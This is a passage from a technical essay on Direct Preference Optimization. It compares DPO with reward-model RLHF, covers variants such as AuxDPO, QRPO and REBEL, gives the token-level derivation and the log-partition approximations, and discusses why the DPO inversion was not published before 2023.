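If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO has to raise θ to match people's 73 percent preference for the first, which lowers the average reward below the reference policy's average of 1. The example assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one-third, so neither noise nor narrow coverage is the cause. If most comparisons are instead between the second and third responses, the average reward rises, but the policy moves so far from the reference that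 it scores worse than the reference on the penalized objective.

Two-stage RLHF with accurate rewards reaches θ ≈ −0.05 regardless of the counts, because its second stage averages rewards over the policy's own outputs. It can't end with a lower average reward than the reference, because the reference is an available policy and has zero KL penalty. This advantage depends on a reward model that can express rewards that the policy's log-ratios cannot. If the reward model had the same limits as the log-ratios, it would make the same errors as DPO, as the theorem of Swamy and colleagues implies.

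Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to each answer's implicit reward during training. A penalty restricts these numbers to reward changes that would not alter the RLHF solution, such as adding the same amount to the first two rewards in the example. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 can be split into two parts: −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which θ = −0.05 approximately produces, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which δ supplies. Training can then match all the preferences without moving θ away from the RLHF solution.

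AuxDPO outscored DPO when both were used to train Llama-3.1-8B and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4 percent correctly. After training on general chat preferences, the score was 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. After training on other MMLU-Pro questions, it was 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. These experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches it. The theory covers only values of β large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

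### From whole answers to tokens

The original derivation treats an answer as a single action, although a language model chooses it one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived DPO again for individual tokens, using the same relation as Trust-PCL without a discount. If s is the prompt and the text so far, a the next token, s' the text after adding it, and V the soft value function, then

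$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which measures how much the token improves the answer's expected outcome. Summing the advantages over each of two answers to the same prompt and subtracting one total from the other cancels every value term, which gives the original DPO loss.

Suppose the three outputs each have two tokens. The first two outputs begin with token A and the third with token B, and any reward is given at the last token. At β = 1, the value is 1.027 at the start, 0.497 after A and 2 after B.

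| Output | First token's reward | First token's log-ratio | Second token's reward | Second token's log-ratio | Total log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.530 | 0 | −0.497 | −1.027 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.530 | 1 | 0.503 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.973 | 2 | 0 | 0.973 |

In output 3, the whole reward is given at the second token, but that token's log-ratio is zero because the reward was already certain after B. The log-ratios assign all the credit to the choice of B. A token's log-ratio is therefore a good measure of how much choosing that token mattered, but a poor estimate of the reward given at that token.

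Adding a difference of values, V(s') − V(s), to every reward is a form of potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such shaping does not change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves preferences between complete answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore find the optimal policy for any token-level reward, even though it cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same relation and shows that a policy is optimal exactly when some Q-function satisfies it.

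To illustrate credit assignment, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues altered a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model identified both errors, though the evidence is only a few such examples. They also searched for the most probable complete answer using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial answers, or beams, at each step. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

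As in path consistency learning, the values are certain to cancel only if each action has a predictable result. An agent that calls a search engine or talks to a user cannot be sure what will come next. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the rule for such cases. The best policy reweights the agent's actions but leaves the probabilities of outside events unchanged.

In the earlier coin-flip example, where heads earns 1 and tails earns 0, people whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer the run with heads 73 percent of the time. Both runs contain the same action and have log-ratios of zero, so DPO predicts an even split. A reward model that takes the flip's result as input can fit the preference exactly.

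Contrastive Preference Learning (Hejna et al., 2024) avoids the problem by using a preference model in which people compare the advantages of the decisions in each run, not the rewards. Log-ratios are advantages, so they can enter the loss directly, with no values left to cancel. The model is reasonable if people judge how well an agent acted, but not if they prefer the run that turned out better.

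### Offline and online training with the same optimizer

The theorem of Swamy and colleagues predicts no difference between DPO on a fixed dataset and training with a reward model, but they found a large one in their experiments. Swamy and colleagues cite four earlier comparisons from 2024, led by Tajwar, Xu, Song and Tang, that also favoured online methods, which train on new answers from the current policy. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, so both the optimizer and the data differed. To keep the optimizer the same, Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both types of training.

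They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. For offline training, they ran DPO on human comparisons. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model, then drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The settings and number of training steps were the same, and GPT-4o judged the results over three runs. Online training won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller parts of the dataset. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

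The gain is surprising because the reward model's scores contain no information about human preferences beyond what was in the original comparisons. More samples alone don't explain it, because nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely improved the win rate. Differences in regularization don't explain it either, because both versions used the same loss and β.

Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's log-ratios. Removing the reference model from the log-ratios helped, but a score made by adding up token log-probabilities still did worse than a single score for the whole answer.

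Their explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, a few comparisons can teach a reward model that paths to the exit are better than others. Learning the policy directly requires comparisons that show which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule first, and reinforcement learning then derives the complicated behaviour from it. DPO has to learn the behaviour directly, because its log-ratios are advantages that already account for future tokens.

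Two further tests support this account. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so writing them should be about as simple as judging them, and online training improved the offline model by at most about 1 percentage point. The second replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires the human summary, and a model that had this summary could simply reproduce it. Online training brought no improvement in this test. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simple in this task.

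If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear with enough comparisons. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of that and suggest that the dataset was too small. Misspecification could also produce a steady gap, because more data would not remove the misspecification, but it does not obviously explain the ROUGE-L result. The experiment covers one summarization dataset, one family of models and an online version of DPO, so it provides good evidence for the value of a reward model but little about PPO.

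Developers can also combine the approaches. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that Llama 3's developers ran DPO for several rounds with β = 0.1, drawing new answers from the latest model and updating the reference in each round.

### Numeric rewards

In programming and mathematics, a computer can often score each answer, for example by the share of tests that a program passes. The policy can then learn from one answer at a time, but Z(x) no longer cancels from the inversion without a second answer. *REBEL* (2024) returns to pairs and uses least squares to fit the difference between two answers' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, which is the loss that path consistency suggests for pairs. It then collects new answers and repeats. Unlike a preference label, the difference in rewards records how much better one answer is.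 Matrenok and colleagues object that the loss may lower the probability of one answer even when both are better than what the model currently produces.

Another option is to estimate Z(x). DRO (Richemond and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to do this alongside the policy, as path consistency learning does with its value network. Averaging exp(r/β) over sampled answers is simpler, but Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1.

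Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), changes the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. The new reward is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. If ties are rare, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original rewards were. Hence

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

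At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.770. The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of answers above the 77th percentile and lowers that of the rest. The best answers become ten times as probable as under the reference, while a median answer keeps about 7 percent of its original probability. QRPO estimates an answer's rank from a sample of the reference model's answers, between 1 and 20 per prompt in these experiments.

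Using the quantile reward gives an exact Z but changes the objective. Ranks discard how much rewards differ, so the optimum for the quantile reward is generally not the optimum for the original one. Matrenok and colleagues show that the quantile optimum resembles drawing 1/β + 1 answers from the reference model and keeping the best, which at β = 0.1 means the best of 11.

They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for length. They trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data. The chat scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the programming scores are average pass rates on LeetCode problems.

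| Model and task | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, chat (Magpie-Air data) | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, chat (UltraFeedback data) | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, chat (Magpie-Air data) | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, chat (UltraFeedback data) | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, programming | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO did best with Llama but had little or no lead over SimPO with Mistral. Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward differences, but this was evidently not enough to improve results. It did clearly worse than DPO in two of the five comparisons and at best about equally well in the other three.

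### Replacing log Z with an average

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in 2025, uses a cheaper substitute. Its developers sampled a group of answers to each problem and used their average reward in place of β log Z(x). *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses this method, which Kimi K2 also used. The policy minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big( \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\beta} \Big)^2\Big],$$

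where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the update and $\bar r(x)$ is its average reward.

The average reward is always at most β log Z(x), and the two are close when β is large. At small β they can be far apart. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and β = 0.1. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.01 but β log Z(x) is 0.540. The exact update would raise the success rate to 99.6 percent.

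With the average in its place, the regression target for correct answers is far too high. Reaching it would multiply their probability by about 20,000, to a total of 199. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the fit has to trade error on correct answers against error on wrong ones. Wrong answers make up 99 percent of the sample, so they dominate the fit. Solving the regression exactly gives a success rate of only 26 percent.

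If the model solves the problem half the time, the same calculation gives 99.7 percent, close to the exact update's 99.9-plus percent. The approximation therefore limits the update mainly on problems the model rarely solves. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* presents these smaller updates as an advantage, because reusing answers from an older version of the model saves computation but can make training unstable.

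*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies the exact update, repeated with the latest policy as the new reference each time. If $p_0$ is the original model's probability of giving a best answer, then after t rounds the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\beta \log(1/p_0)}{t}.$$

In the three-output example with β = 1, $p_0$ is 0.2. After one round, the bound is 1.609 and the actual shortfall is 0.650. After ten rounds, the bound is 0.161 and the actual shortfall is below 0.001. If the original model gave its best answer once in a million attempts, reaching the same bound would take 8.6 times as many rounds.

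## Why the inversion was not published earlier

DPO appeared at the end of May 2023. How late that was depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Year | Time until DPO | What was in print by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | 2007 | 16 years | Exponential weights for fitting a policy |
| First RLHF paper with a KL penalty | 2019 | Under 4 years | Human comparisons, a fixed language model as reference, the formula for the optimum |
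| The Bayesian paper | 2022 | 1 year | A proof of the optimum and a description of learning from pairs |

The sixteen-year gap is misleading because Peters and Schaal had no fixed reference policy and no preference data. Solving their update for the reward would have returned a number that the robot had already measured. Language models that could serve as a reference came later. Lambert's *Life after DPO* (2024) dates the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to 2017 and GPT-2 to 2019.

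The 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues is a fair starting point for measuring the delay, because it contained every ingredient except the inversion. DPO published the inversion a little under four years later. Counted from the Bayesian paper of May 2022, the delay is only a year, which needs little explanation. Few groups trained language models on human comparisons before 2022, so probably few people were in a position to notice the inversion.

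### The partition function as a deterrent

Z(x) was hard to estimate. MPO needed extra samples to do it, AWR omitted it, and AWAC performed worse with an estimate than without one. Researchers who judged the formula by whether it could produce a policy therefore had good reason to put it aside.

People who fitted preference models already knew that comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues call this a "well-known under-specification issue". Since β log Z(x) affects only that level, a person who had written down the inversion needed only this fact to remove Z(x) and finish the derivation.

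The cancellation is just as short in other settings. In *D2PO*, Kim, Choi and Han (2026) use preferences to tune the sampling settings of image generators. They describe the generator's output with an exponential distribution. They do not compute its partition function, which cancels in one line when they compare two images for the same prompt and starting noise.

The difficulty of estimating the partition function Z(x) therefore better explains why few people tried to use the formula than why those who tried got no further. Even the first explanation is an inference, because the earlier papers document the difficulty but not that it led anyone to abandon an attempt at DPO.

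### Known rewards and reusable reward models

Most users of the formula already had their rewards. In robotics and games the environment supplied them, and path consistency learning also used directly observed rewards. Even Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper included both the formula and human comparisons, which DPO later combined, used the formula only in the experiment where an automatic classifier provided the reward.

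Preference researchers had a reason not to look for a shortcut, because a separate reward model is useful in itself. Developers can test it on held-out comparisons before training the policy. They can also use it to pick the best of many sampled answers, or to score answers to prompts that no labeler has seen, which is how PPO could train on additional Reddit posts in the DPO paper's summarization experiment. In *RLHF 201*, a January 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, Nathan Lambert adds that developers can train the reward model on one set of prompts and the policy on another. DPO trains both at once, so developers can't choose different prompts for each.

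Some preference researchers gave up rewards, so they had no mapping from rewards to policies to invert. According to Rafailov and colleagues, theorists of dueling bandits replace the optimal policy with a "von Neumann winner", a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. This goal makes sense even when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, choosing each answer a third of the time is a von Neumann winner.

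The usual design of a reward model may also have made the shortcut harder to see. Developers often take a copy of the supervised language model, add a layer that produces a single number, and train the copy on the same logistic loss that DPO uses. DPO keeps the original output layer and calculates the score from the token probabilities, a change that takes four lines of code in Lambert's course notes.

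The change is small in code, but it requires an unusual idea of what a reward is. Seven months after the DPO paper, Lambert still described its reward to Latent Space as "very odd" and said he had no intuition yet for what the log-ratios mean. This is only one person's reaction, but he had led RLHF work at Hugging Face, so it didn't come from unfamiliarity with the subject.

The division between researchers who worked with rewards and those who worked with preferences was never complete. Wirth and colleagues combined preferences with a REPS update in 2016, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley discussed both the closed-form optimum and pairwise comparisons in 2022. The division therefore doesn't explain why these two groups didn't publish the inversion. But like everyone else, they assumed that learning a reward comes first and finding a policy comes second.

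### Problems with many steps

Robotics researchers faced another difficulty, because the value terms usually remain in the comparison when a problem has many steps. According to Recall's summary of the DPO team's Stanford lecture, DPO does not work for control problems in the classical formulation. For these problems, it needs a preference model based on the quality of each decision, like that of Contrastive Preference Learning.

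This is a good but incomplete explanation of why robotics did not produce a version of DPO in the years after 2007. Some robotics problems were simple enough to allow one. Peters and Schaal tested reward-weighted regression only on immediate rewards, so each decision was independent of the others, much like an answer to a prompt. In a deterministic environment, two complete runs from the same starting state also share a partition function. The formula for whole episodes in the Trust-PCL paper would have made it possible to compare such runs in 2017.

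The difficulty does not arise for complete answers to a single prompt, so it can explain the early part of the delay but not the last four years.

It may still have had an indirect effect through the algorithms that language researchers borrowed. PPO came from a field where problems have many steps, and RLHF developers adopted it for a problem that could be written as a single step. Rafailov and colleagues contrast their approach with "coercing the preference learning problem into a standard RL setting" to use existing algorithms. Lambert made a similar point to Latent Space, calling the reinforcement learning view of language models "pretty contrived" and saying that RLHF's "weird lineage of tools" could have turned out differently.

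### Separate fields and scattered credit

According to Rafailov and colleagues, RLHF combined two bodies of work, one on training language models with reinforcement learning for various purposes and one on learning from human preferences in general. The formula came from other sources. Lambert points out that control theorists work with costs and reinforcement learning researchers with rewards, while RLHF starts from preferences, and that each change of terms brings different assumptions.

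Language researchers could also be wary of reinforcement learning. The developers of Llama 2, an open model Meta released in July 2023, wrote that the field had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field for those in the NLP research community". They had known it mainly for its instability and were surprised by how effective it was. Researchers who avoided reinforcement learning were unlikely to read the appendix of the MPO paper, where the inversion appears.

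Yet the fields had many connections. Citations lead from the first RLHF paper through Sequence Tutor back to Todorov, and Christiano, Finn, Norouzi and Ermon each worked on both language models and methods related to the inversion. Without a systematic count, the claim that researchers in these fields rarely cited one another remains an impression.

Later papers credit different sources for the optimum. Yang and colleagues credit Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, cite the 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression and the 2019 paper on AWR. Kim, Choi and Han say that DPO itself provides the closed-form solution.

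| Paper | Credit for the optimum | How well the credit fits |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Exponential distribution over paths, but no pretrained reference policy |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Peters and Schaal, 2007; Peng and colleagues, 2019 | The first has no explicit KL penalty; the second derives the formula from a KL limit |
| Kim and colleagues | DPO, 2023 | The DPO paper contains the formula but credits earlier work |

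The AWR paper is the best match among the earlier works in the table. Chittepu and colleagues name two of the four papers that the DPO paper cited, so they may have taken the attribution from it, though this is a guess.

These three papers show that the formula has no agreed origin, though they are too few to be a survey, and a paper from 2024 or later can't show what anyone knew in 2019. A researcher who looks for the formula under "maximum entropy", "weighted regression" or "KL control" will find different papers that use it differently, and only some of them include the inversion. This could have slowed a search. But the DPO team did not need to search for the formula, and neither did the Ziegler and Korbak teams, which had both stated it.

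### Laboratories with a working PPO system

A laboratory with enough experience of RLHF to have solved PPO's engineering problems had less to gain from replacing it than a university group still facing them. OpenAI had already used PPO to make InstructGPT. In the passage Lambert quotes, the Llama 2 developers call reinforcement learning highly effective for its cost and time. In January 2024 Lambert told Latent Space that Google and OpenAI were not using DPO because they had the resources for something more complicated, and he mentioned rumours that PPO and similar methods still produced the best models.

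RLHF with PPO takes a lot of compute at any model size because it trains several language models and repeatedly samples from one of them, so an alternative would have saved some of it. A laboratory satisfied with PPO might not have looked hard for an alternative, but that doesn't explain why nobody there came across one in the course of other work.

Alternatively, a laboratory may have found the method and kept it private. A targeted web search turned up no first-hand claim of this, and the closest second-hand evidence suggests otherwise. Lambert told Latent Space that he had asked a former OpenAI employee, who co-wrote some of the company's earlier RLHF papers, about DPO, and that the person replied, "I wish we had thought of that."

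Lambert did not name this person, who may not have known about every project at OpenAI and could hardly speak for other companies. In the same interview, Lambert said he thought OpenAI was sharing less than it knew. The lack of a claim to have had the method earlier is therefore weak evidence that no laboratory had it. The reply is some evidence against OpenAI's RLHF researchers all having considered DPO and rejected it, since at least one of them regarded it as a missed opportunity.

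### Models, data and motive

University researchers needed open models and preference data to test a method like DPO. The following resources appear in the DPO experiments.

| Resource | Developer | Public release | Use in the DPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Stanford researchers | 2011 | Prompts for the sentiment task |
| GPT-2-large | OpenAI | 2019 | Model for the sentiment task |
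| Comparisons of Reddit summaries | OpenAI | 2020 | Preference pairs for summarization |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 2021 | Model for summarization |
| Helpful and Harmless dialogues | Anthropic | 2022 | Preference pairs for dialogue |
| trlX, an RLHF library | CarperAI | 2022 | Ready-made PPO implementation |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 2023 | Model for dialogue |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | Judge of summaries and replies |

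Open-source developers supplied trained models as well as raw materials. Rafailov and colleagues used CarperAI's supervised summarization model, a version of GPT-J trained on human-written summaries. They also compared DPO with a PPO-trained Pythia model that another developer had put online. Ready-made components like these must have helped them put the paper together in three weeks. Five of the eight resources date from 2021 or later, which fits the view that universities could not have produced the same paper much earlier.

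Researchers could have run a smaller experiment earlier. DPO's sentiment experiment needed only film reviews, GPT-2-large and a classifier, and Ziegler and colleagues had used the same model for RLHF in 2019. From 2021, researchers could also have trained GPT-J on OpenAI's summary comparisons and asked people to judge the results. The sentiment experiment tests the mathematics most directly, so a lack of resources cannot explain the whole delay from 2019 to 2023.

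Researchers had the resources to do this work before they had a strong motive. According to Recall's summary of the Stanford lecture, researchers had long applied reinforcement learning to language models, but the practice became prominent with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, six months before the DPO paper. Lambert recalls some uncertainty even in early 2023 about whether RLHF would be important. Before ChatGPT, a substitute for PPO that needed less compute would have solved a problem that few people outside a handful of companies had. By the spring of 2023, many groups, including the DPO authors, were struggling with PPO.

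Others adopted the method so quickly that there was evidently a large unmet demand for it, which supports this account. Lambert told Latent Space that he and Hamish Ivison, at the Allen Institute for AI, applied the Zephyr model's settings unchanged to a 70-billion-parameter model. The first run produced Tülu 2, which others were soon using. According to Recall's summary, the DPO authors said that developers had at one point used DPO for nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's open-model leaderboard.

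Quick adoption cannot show that demand caused the discovery, because a useful method would have spread quickly in 2023 regardless of who found it or why. Quick adoption does make another explanation plausible, that an earlier version might have attracted little attention. Even in 2023, developers needed months to make DPO work well. A researcher who tried the same loss in 2020, with less data and a weaker model, could have seen a modest result and moved on, though no such case is documented.

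### Other methods from spring 2023

Other researchers were looking for ways around reinforcement learning at about the same time, as we would expect if changed circumstances were the main cause. In April 2023, Zheng Yuan and colleagues introduced RRHF, which trains a language model to give higher-ranked answers a higher average log-probability per token. In May, Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google introduced SLiC-HF, which learns from preferred and rejected answers. Inverse Preference Learning, a method for robots, came out the same month.

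The SLiC-HF loss shows how close a method could come to DPO without using the formula for the optimum. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x).$$

The first term is positive until the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a margin δ. The second term, weighted by λ, raises the probability of a target answer from supervised training and keeps the model near its starting point. Neither term contains a log-ratio to a reference model.

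The first term also treats the strength of a preference differently. Suppose that a share p of labelers prefers one answer to another, and let d be the difference between the answers' log-probabilities. For d between −δ and δ, the average of the first term is

$$p(\delta - d) + (1-p)(\delta + d) = \delta - (2p-1)\,d.$$

If p is above one half, this falls as d rises, until d reaches δ. Beyond that point, only the labelers who disagree contribute to the loss, and it starts to rise. The best difference is thus δ whether 55 or 95 percent of labelers prefer the first answer. In DPO, the log-ratios of the two answers should differ by

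$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which at β = 1 is 0.20 for a share of 55 percent and 2.94 for 95 percent. This dependence on p is what makes the result the exponentiated-reward policy, and it comes from the inversion.

In spring 2023, several groups were looking for a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning, which suggests that changed circumstances explain the timing of DPO's goal. Finn's warning that someone else might publish first also fits this explanation. There is less support for it in the case of the inversion itself, because RRHF and SLiC-HF reached the goal without it, and Hejna and Sadigh used a related inversion, from IQ-Learn, that keeps a separate Q-function.

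No independent derivation of the DPO loss from those months is documented. Anyone working on one would have had little reason to finish it after the DPO paper appeared on 29 May, so the lack of a second paper is only weak evidence that the idea was unusual. Better evidence is that the group was discussing both weighted regression as a replacement for PPO and rewards that add up token by token. Many groups in 2023 had a reason to avoid PPO, but probably fewer were discussing both subjects at once.
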